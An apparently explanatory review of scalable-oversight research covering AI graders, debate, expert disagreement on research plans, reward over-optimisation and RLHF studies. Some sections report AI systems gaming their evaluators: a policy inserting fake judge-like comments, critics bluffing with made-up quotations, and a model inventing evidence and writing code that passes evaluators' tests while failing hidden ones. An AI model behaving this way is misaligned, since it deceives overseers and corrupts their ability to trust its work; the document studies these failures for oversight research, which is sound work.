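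The reviewers had read the full papers, so they might have marked down studies for disappointing results. To check, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The models still approved 65% of the proposals the researchers called unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so this check does not show how well people do at the task. The test covers only machine learning and models from early 2026 or before.

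Some evidence suggests that better instructions could help. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The model could recognise a gross flaw, and a good rubric might direct it to subtler ones. In Gunjal and colleagues' tests, rubrics made graders of every size more accurate, with the largest gains for small ones. However, a grading system with access to the research literature still approved 66% of unsound proposals at its most balanced setting.

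AI graders may also prefer AI-written text. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) had people and AI models review proposals for eight research projects. Human experts rated the AI-written proposals about as highly as the human-written ones, but AI reviewers favoured the AI-written ones. Training on such reviews could reward a recognisable AI style over scientific substance.

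Shared errors also limit panels of AI graders. *SLMJury* (2026) took the five small models that were best at judging whether answers were correct and tested them in panels of three. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time and the best single model 89.55%, because the strongest models mostly made the same mistakes.

### Critics and debate

Checking a reported flaw is often much quicker than finding one. A reviewer might need days to work through a 40-page research plan, but only minutes to confirm a critic's point that the control group on page 31 also receives the treatment. An AI critic could search for flaws and leave the verdict to a person. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites experiments from 2022 and 2024 in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critics sometimes reported flaws that did not exist.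 Larger models were better critics, but they also produced work that was harder to criticise.

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable AI systems argue over an answer and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides who is right. The winner gets the higher reward, so each side has a reason to look hard for the other's mistakes and expose them. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. A system defending a false claim has to defend every step of its argument, while its opponent needs to find only one flaw that the judge can recognize.

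In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe mixed results from early tests of debate. In 2022, short debates between people about a long text did not make judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, debates helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. Results in 2024 were positive when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and weaker when everyone had the same information. Elasky and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the benefit came from debaters finding useful quotations rather than helping the judge assess an argument.

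Kenton and colleagues provide the strongest evidence so far that debate can improve training. They trained a policy to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its answers. In the ordinary version, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic that attacked the solution before the judge decided. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the solver and critic were each rewarded with the share in their favour. If six favoured the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The team used the correct answers only to measure what the policy had learned, not to train it.

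Without a critic, the policy soon learned to fool the judge. It declared problems faulty and inserted comments made to look like the judge's own, a trick that appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the policy's accuracy stayed close to its peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a policy trained on the correct answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap. The stability may matter more than the two extra points, because with research plans, trainers have no correct answers they can use to decide when to stop.

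This success depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long arguments. When the team weakened the judge, the critic also bluffed and made up quotations. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will usually learn to exploit the judge unless trainers restrict them. In 2026, another team trained debaters on mathematics and also found that the solver improved while the critic learned to mislead the judge.

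A critic also needs knowledge the judge lacks. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed and criticised answers, and the weaker one judged them. Debate made the judge substantially more accurate in three pairs, mainly by stopping it from approving wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a correct answer. The judges in those two pairs also checked fewer claims for themselves after a critique, and treated the critic's view as one more opinion. In the successful pairs, a single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds had no measurable effect.

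In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 human judges on claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among those who read a debate, but went from 51% to 49% among those who questioned a single AI adviser arguing for one of the statements. Guessing would score 50%, and the debate group happened to start below that, so part of its gain may be a drift back towards chance. It still finished about nine points ahead of the other group.

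Combining the verdicts of several people who had read the same debate, and giving confident verdicts more weight, raised accuracy to 65%. AI judges gained much less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. This is a reason to be cautious about replacing the human judge with a small model. The human task also differed from judging research, since each claim had a known answer and the debates were short.

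### Arguments too long to follow

Debate is weakest when the judge cannot follow the deciding argument. Suppose a conclusion depends on 200 steps, one of which contains a subtle error. The critic may have good reason to doubt the conclusion without being able to find the bad step. A judge who checked ten steps at random would have a 5% chance of finding it, and would otherwise see an argument that looked sound and in which the critic could not identify an error. An honest debater has a similar problem if the correct argument is long and the false one is short. Kenton and colleagues' word limit makes this worse, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

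Defenders have replied partly with theory. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2023 form of debate in which an honest debater needs only modest computation and a dishonest one gains nothing from having far more. A 2025 version aims to deal with persuasive arguments that nobody can easily check. These are mathematical results about idealised debaters, and their assumptions may not hold for arguments about which research is worth doing.

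*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests an alternative to debate in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. With one pair of advisers, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average compared with debate, but stronger judges did slightly better with debate. A judge who cannot follow a dispute may find it easier to check an agreement, though two advisers with the same blind spot could agree on something false.

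A long task can also be divided into parts that a person can judge. Leike and colleagues' 2018 programme relied on this idea, as people would train AI assistants on easier judgements, then use the assistants' help to judge harder work. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, tested a simple form of division on website design. Their system turned a vague request, such as a site for sharing recipes, into a tree of small decisions. At each branch the user could choose or rank options, or answer "don't know" or "don't care". The system used the answers to decide what to ask next, then wrote a full specification.

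The team measured the share of the user's hidden requirements that the specification met. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, that share rose from 36% after an ordinary conversation to 55% with the tree, a relative gain of 54%. But the best alternative, a standard coding tool that asked no questions, reached 46%. A language model simulated most of the users.

Dividing the work helped here because the users knew what they wanted and only had trouble expressing it. A scientist can also say whether a control is adequate or a sample large enough. It is less clear how to divide the question of whether a project is worth doing, since the project's value may depend on how its parts fit together. Small errors also add up. If a judgement depends on 20 answers, each is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all 20 will be right only about 36% of the time.

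### Correcting for what the rater believed

The methods so far try to improve a judgement before the rater gives it, but trainers could also reinterpret a mistaken rating afterwards. When raters approved of the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object, they were right that grasping was good but wrong about what the robot had done. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose that trainers work out what the rater believed the AI had done and credit that behaviour.

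Lang's earlier work with Foote described a rater's beliefs as probabilities over everything the AI system might have done, which would be impossible to write down for a real task. The newer proposal assumes that people think in terms of *features*, such as whether an object was grasped. The rating and the true value are then

$$\text{rating} = \sum_k b_k v_k \qquad\qquad \text{true value} = \sum_k a_k v_k$$

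where v_k is how much the rater values feature k, b_k is how far they believe it is present and a_k is how far it really is.

Suppose a rater gives 8 to a research report that seems to describe a new result with proper controls, and 3 to one that seems to have a new result but no controls. The rater must value a new result at 3 and controls at 5. If trainers then learn from computer logs that the first project never ran its controls, they can correct its score from 8 to 3, so the policy would gain nothing by pretending to have run them.

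This works only if the ratings contain enough variety. If every report had appeared to include both a new result and controls, trainers would know that the two together were worth 8, but not how much of the 8 to deduct for the missing controls. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the rater's beliefs about different pieces of work vary enough to separate all the combinations of features that can occur.

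Trainers will never have a complete list of the features in a rater's head. Lang and Forré show that trainers can use a broader model of the rater's beliefs instead, as long as it can represent everything the true model can and the ratings still determine the values. They suggest building the broader model from the internal representations of a large language model, but their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

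The correction also requires someone to know what really happened. Logs can show whether an agent ran a control or discarded a failed experiment, so the method could help with the hidden shortcuts that worry sceptics. But if a rater overestimates how much a proposed study will matter to science, there is no log from which to get the right figure.

### Testing oversight with non-experts

To test whether this help works, researchers need tasks where someone knows the right answer but the judge does not. Cotra proposed such a test in 2021, called *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. Non-experts use the model, without expert help, to do a task they could not do reliably alone. Experts then check the result. If the non-experts come close to what experts would have achieved, the method may also work when no expert is available.

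*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment with the simplest kind of help, a conversation with a chatbot that often made mistakes. Participants answered specialised exam questions, and questions about a long story they could consult for only five minutes.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
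|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, using the best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, but fell well short of the experts. The study was small, with four participants for each task after the team excluded one unusually strong performer from each group. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn when to trust the model. People supervising new research would not get this feedback.

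*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and copied the model when they did not. Someone who knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score 55%. If they instead copy a model that is right 60% of the time, they will score 76%. These figures are close to the actual scores, yet such a person never catches a mistake by the model. The advantage disappears once the model can answer every question the person can.

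Recchia and colleagues tested 192 people on questions that were hard for non-specialists, using a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This helped when the model was wrong but did not improve accuracy overall. In a second study, people checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

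Carro and colleagues later got better results with debate, so these failures may reflect the limits of simple forms of help more than those of scalable oversight in general. But all these tests used questions with settled answers. For a research plan, experts would have to make the final check, and the test would be only as good as their ability to recognise good research.

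## Whether experts can tell good research from bad

Defenders of human ratings and sceptics disagree about how well experts can judge a research plan. If experienced researchers usually recognise a good plan, most of their mistakes are noise, which trainers can reduce by choosing raters carefully, letting them discuss the plans and averaging their ratings. If researchers don't usually recognise a good plan, reducing the noise only trains the policy to match their preferences more closely.

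Agreement between experts is much easier to measure than accuracy, since it takes only a second opinion. Suppose two raters each pick the better of two plans with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Raters who are right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of pairs, and raters who guess would agree on half. But two raters who always pick the plan with the more fashionable method agree every time, even if fashion has nothing to do with quality. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because if one plan is better and two raters choose differently, one of them must be wrong.

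### Safety researchers and AI-written proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) wanted to know whether AI models share the research judgement of people who work on AI safety. They first had to find out how much those people agree with one another.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Most of the questions came from proposals that professional researchers wrote for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience rated the proposals, with four raters per question. They scored each proposal from 1 (like a typical language model's work) to 5 (like a full-time safety researcher's work) and reported their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

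The team measured agreement by comparing each rater's preferences with those of the two raters in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. Before discussion, agreement was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, it was 68% among raters who reported strong confidence.

Discussion did not always help. Agreement after discussion was 49% when preferences at every level of confidence were counted. Strongly confident raters had already agreed with the other pair 59% of the time before discussion, so the rise to 68% came partly from counting only strongly confident preferences and partly from the discussion itself. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement, so discussion seems to have added something that averaging does not. The evidence is weak, though, because the 68% is based on 65 comparisons and chance could move it by about 11 points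 either way. One rater also supplied more than half of the strongly confident preferences, and three of the ten supplied none.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
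| One rater misread the proposal | 17% |
| One rater did not know of earlier work | 9% |
| Both raters found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements come from misreading, confusing text or unfamiliar literature, and clearer writing and more time could remove many of these. Disagreements that come from different expectations, such as whether a technique will generalise, are harder to resolve because they need an experiment rather than more discussion. Where raters weigh novelty and importance differently, there may be no right answer until the trainers decide what they want.

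### What the filters remove

For the final benchmark, the team kept a pair of proposals only if one rater was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They used no proposal in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 of the 135 proposals. Most pairs combined proposals for different questions, which often had different raters. The team therefore drew one score for each proposal from raters outside the original discussion and checked which was higher. These scores agreed with the benchmark's answer 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another rater had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

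The filters use one rater's confidence and scores, not whether other raters agreed, so the higher figure is a real finding. When a confident researcher sees a large difference between two proposals, other researchers usually see it too. But only about one in twenty comparisons between proposals for the same question passed both filters. The filters remove close calls, and also any proposal so unusual that its raters were unsure how to judge it.

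Training needs the cases that the filters remove, because the reward has to rank several plans for the same request. Ratings limited to clear cases could teach a model to avoid poor plans, but would teach it little about which of several decent plans deserves a year's work.

The team tested 19 AI models on the benchmark, and only Claude Fable 5 scored above chance, narrowly, at 60%. The others scored as low as about 41%. With 92 pairs, each figure could be off by about ten points. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. Many models changed their estimates when the two proposals swapped places. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals had the same question. On the 74 pairs with different questions, Fable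 5 scored 69%.

The comparison with people is uneven, because the models had no partner to discuss the proposals with, and the researchers' own agreement was close to chance before their discussions. We can fairly conclude only that the models did worse than confident researchers who had discussed the proposals.

A more basic objection is that the raters had only ten minutes per proposal. They spent 90 minutes alone with each batch of 15 and another 60 minutes discussing it. Ten minutes is too short to search the literature or work out whether an experiment is feasible, so the study may have measured first impressions. The team's own experience supports the objection. In December 2025 the team entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round without telling the selectors. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. Baig and colleagues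 attribute this partly to the limits of quick review and partly to models' ability to write good proposals.

### Two committees for the same papers

Conference reviewers spend longer on each piece of work and can read its results. NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that Leike cites in defence of human judgement, has twice tested how consistent its reviewers are, in 2014 and 2021, by sending a random tenth of submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

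| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees made different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Different decisions expected if committees accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees did better than a lottery, but different reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Many were borderline. When the organisers of the 2021 experiment showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews, the leaders said in 48% of responses that the paper could have gone either way. In another 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they preferred the other's. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts, so even a unanimous verdict can depend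 on who happened to be on the committee.

The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, with only three in common. Disagreement was 8% lower than random choice would have produced, compared with 35% lower for ordinary acceptance. Some of this disagreement may have arisen because presentations were also chosen for broad appeal. Still, training that favours the highest-rated work relies on the judgements that were least consistent here.

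To see where the inconsistency came from, Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into three parts:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here f is the part of paper i's score that all reviewers share, b is reviewer j's general leniency, and ε is the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. The variances were 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for ε, so after correcting for leniency, about half of the variation in scores was personal opinion. f is called the paper's objective quality, but it would also contain any mistake that all the reviewers made.

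Seven years later, they compared the scores with citations, an imperfect but independent measure of quality. Among the 414 accepted papers the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Accepted papers cover a narrower range of scores, which lowers any correlation, so the difference between the two groups may be smaller than these figures suggest.

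*The Review Lottery* (2026) is the closest thing to a later repetition. It uses reviews from another conference, ICLR, between 2017 and 2025 to simulate pairs of committees. With three reviewers per paper, the simulated disagreement matches the 2021 result. Journals do not seem to be more consistent. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts an older test in which researchers resubmitted published papers to the journals that had published them. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Nine papers went through review again, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". Journals that reject most submissions might have rejected as many by drawing lots, but in that case the reviewers' confident reasons were little evidence of the papers' quality.

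### Ideas rated before and after the work

Two Stanford studies tested how much harder it is to judge research plans than finished papers. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 language-processing researchers to each write one idea for better ways to prompt language models. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, and a language model rewrote all the ideas in one style. Then 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from.

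They rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas, at 5.64 against 4.84 out of 10. Their overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). The safety researchers in the *TASTE* study similarly preferred proposals that AI models rated as more novel and less tractable.

The reviewers spent 32 minutes on each idea, about three times as long as the safety researchers, and still disagreed. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into halves, used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half could tell them apart. The agreement rate was 56.1%, compared with 66.0% for NeurIPS reviewers in 2021 and 71.9% for ICLR reviewers in 2024, who were judging complete papers. Extra time alone is evidently not enough, although the reviewers of the ideas did not discuss them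 with one another.

In the second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea from the first study. People had written 19 of the ideas and the AI system had written 24. The researchers could adjust details of the experiments but not the central method, and they spent an average of 103 hours on the work before writing a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers then rated the papers, again without knowing whose ideas they were.

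| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before anyone carried out the ideas, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, because their scores had fallen significantly more. The human ideas' final lead could be due to chance, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but not that the human ideas were better.

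The reviewers' comments help explain the change. Reviewers of the bare ideas often assumed that the method would work, and some said that everything depended on the results. Reviewers of the papers could see when a method barely improved on a simple alternative. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which the earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. In six AI projects, the researchers ran an automatic test instead of the proposed study with human participants, which made the work less impressive. Excluding those six projects did not change the conclusions.

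Ratings also failed to pick out the better ideas within each group. The correlation between overall scores before and after was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For the AI ideas' excitement scores it was −0.32, so ideas rated more exciting before tended, if anything, to be rated less exciting after. The groups are small and both sets of scores are noisy, so there could still be a modest positive relationship that these data don't show.

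The reversal shows the risk of rewarding plans before anyone has carried them out. Trainers who used the first set of ratings would have pushed a policy towards ideas like the AI system's, which reviewers expected to be more effective by 1.2 points. After about 100 hours of work on each idea, that advantage had become a deficit of 0.7 points. The result comes from one narrow kind of research and a 2024 model, and the later scores are still people's opinions. But they are a better guide to whether the ideas worked, because they are based on completed experiments.

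### When agreement is misleading

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, a study led from the Kavli IPMU institute at the University of Tokyo, shows that agreement among raters and accuracy do not always go together. Experts supplied the title, background and goal of eight projects in physics and astronomy. A human researcher and three AI assistants each wrote a one-page plan for every project, making 32 in total. Four senior researchers and two AI models then scored the plans from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them.

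| Who wrote the plan | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |
| ChatGPT | 3.25 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
| Claude | 3.52 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek | 3.74 | 4.53 | 4.41 |

The two AI reviewers rated AI-written plans almost a point higher than human-written ones. Neither favoured its own developer's model, and both gave their highest marks to ChatGPT's plans, which the human reviewers liked least. The human reviewers did not prefer AI-written plans, although they guessed correctly more than 70% of the time whether a person or an AI had written a plan.

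The two AI reviewers agreed closely and often pointed to the same features of a plan, while the four people often disagreed. *APRES* (2026) likewise found that committees of language models can be much more consistent than the NeurIPS committees were. But the AI reviewers' consistency doesn't show that they judged the physics plans well, because nobody carried the plans out. They may have seen merit that the people missed, or they may simply have liked a certain style. There were also only eight projects, so a few thin human plans had a large effect on the averages.

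Experts can agree with each other and still be wrong. In the early 1980s, most doctors believed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A panel of specialists would probably have given a low rating to a plan to look for a bacterial cause. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found the bacterium that causes most ulcers, and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

Two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would agree perfectly and choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence conclude from this kind of case that if reviewers are bound to make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones, so that a good paper rejected by one committee has a chance with the next. Similarly, if raters share a prejudice, discussion and confidence filters could deny an unusual plan a second chance.

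### What would show that ratings predict results

The direct test is to rate many research plans, carry out a random sample of them and see whether the higher-rated ones do better. The sample has to include plans the raters disliked, or nobody will find out whether any of those were good. The people who carry out the plans should not know the ratings, and the measure of success should depend as little as possible on whether others in the raters' field like the result.

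Ratings would not have to be very accurate to be useful. In the earlier model of selection, where the trainers keep the best-rated of 100 plans, the average quality of that plan, in standard deviations above the mean, is 2.51 times the correlation between ratings and quality. With a correlation of 0.3, the plan would be about three quarters of a standard deviation better than the mean. With a correlation of 0.05, like the one between scores and citations for accepted NeurIPS papers, it would be about an eighth of a standard deviation better.

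Telling these cases apart would take more projects than anyone has yet run. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers would need to carry out about 85 plans, roughly twice as many as in the Stanford study. At 103 hours each, that is nearly 9,000 hours of work. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 would take about 194 plans. AI agents that can run machine learning experiments make such a test practical in that field, but a positive result there would not show that experts can judge a ten-year programme in biology.

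## Whether training finds and exploits raters' mistakes

Even a good test of how well ratings predict results is limited, because it measures raters on plans that the policy wrote before training, and training changes the plans. Suppose half of a policy's plans are sound, and raters approve 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the flawed ones. Raters then approve 60% of all plans, and 75% of the approved plans are sound. If the policy merely picks up the raters' mistakes, these rates stay the same and trainers can allow for them. But if training shifts the flawed plans towards flaws that raters miss, the approval rate for flawed plans might rise to 48%. Raters would then approve 69% of all plans, which would look like progress, but half the plans would still be flawed and only 65% of the approved ones would be sound.

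### How over-optimisation develops

The first careful measurements date from 2022. Researchers can only see when a higher reward stops meaning better work if they know the true value of a very large number of answers, and human ratings on that scale cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then selected answers that a small reward model scored highly, or trained a language model to produce them, and checked those answers with the large reward model.

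They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In both cases, the large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the large model's score, R:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

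Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, α sets how fast the work improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement is lost. (This β is unrelated to the drift penalty.) In best-of-n sampling, if, for example, α is 1 and β is 0.25, the score peaks at a distance of 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. It falls back to its starting level at a distance of 4, or the best of about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it later predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

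Simple noise cannot produce this fall. In the earlier model of selection, where errors were normal and independent of quality, harder selection always gave a better winner. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping.

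Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the work improved for longer and reached a higher peak. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. According to the reinforcement learning formula, collecting fresh ratings in several rounds should delay the fall but would not recover what is lost to ordinary noise. The drift penalty did no better than stopping early.

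A policy with 6 billion parameters went wrong at almost the same distance from its starting point as one with 1.2 billion, and by about the same amount, so the more capable policy did not exploit the reward model more. But the team tried only these two sizes, and thought neither was capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly to fit people's choices. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality.

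Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the number of ratings to the picture. Their stand-in for people had 70 billion parameters and labelled up to 300,000 pairs. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence from the starting policy. Once K is larger than about log M, further training gains nothing and risks making the work worse. The logarithm means that ratings quickly bring diminishing returns. By this formula, a million comparisons support only about 41% more improvement than a thousand. If the same holds for research plans, buying more expert ratings would be an expensive way to postpone over-optimisation.

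All three studies measured the prediction gap, because each treated a model's verdict as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that human labellers may also choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and that the experiment could not detect this. To find out whether training also exploits people's mistakes, researchers need human raters and a task with known answers.

### Wrong answers that people approve

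Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using 150 hours of human evaluation. In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The team hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and gave them three minutes to decide whether the model was right. They could consult the passage, but at around 5,000 tokens it was too long to read in full. In the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could write their own tests and run the code. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

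Both models had about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, the team trained one version with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model built from users' choices between chatbot answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they simulated a rater instead. It approved any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because evaluators in a pilot had relied on about two simple tests per program. Its verdicts matched those of real evaluators almost as well as the evaluators' verdicts matched one another.

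| | Reading, reward model for this task | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts: before → after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved: before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models hardly became more accurate. The last row counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not come from a change in which questions it failed. After training with the first reward model, evaluators were less accurate than chance.

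Carelessness does not explain the result. In the reading task, evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Nor was the result due to a few gullible people, since 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward model, made more mistakes when judging the trained model.

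The evaluators' comments show how the wrong answers persuaded them. In the reading task, the model already invented evidence before training, but much of it was irrelevant or contradicted the model's own answer. After training, the invented evidence supported the answer. On a question about what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong option with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator agreed, citing those statistics. The trained model also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, and its reasoning errors were harder to spot.

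Wrong programs changed in a similar way. Before training, they typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests while failing most of the hidden tests that decided whether they were correct. One program passed only 26.8% of the hidden tests, but its evaluator was certain it was right because it had passed four of the evaluator's own. The trained model also wrote code with fewer functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators could not follow the code, so they relied on their tests, and the simulated rater had rewarded the model for passing such tests.

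The team then rewarded the models for correctness, measured by the known answers in the reading task and all the hidden tests in the programming task. This time the models became more accurate. Evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell, and their approval of wrong answers rose far less than before. In the reading task, the reward did not depend on the models' arguments, which remained unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure. So reinforcement learning does not by itself make wrong answers more persuasive. It did so in the earlier training because the reward did not distinguish persuasive answers from correct ones.

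The study was limited by its small models, hurried evaluators and simulated reward for programs. Wen and colleagues did not test how evaluators with more expertise would have done, or whether detailed comments would have been harder to exploit than verdicts of right or wrong.

### A critique and a failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, neither reward model saw the story, so neither could check an answer. The policy saw only the story's opening, and according to a check with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of these shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original code, the policy learned to answer about 98% of questions with the same letter. Since the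 policy could not learn to answer correctly, it is unsurprising that it learned to sound convincing.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer policy model that reasoned before answering, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but removed most of the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance. It still did not fall as the reward rose, so the original decline seems to have depended on details of the set-up.

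The programming task had a milder version of the same issue. The experiment's code cut off the descriptions of about a third of the problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators struggled to read.

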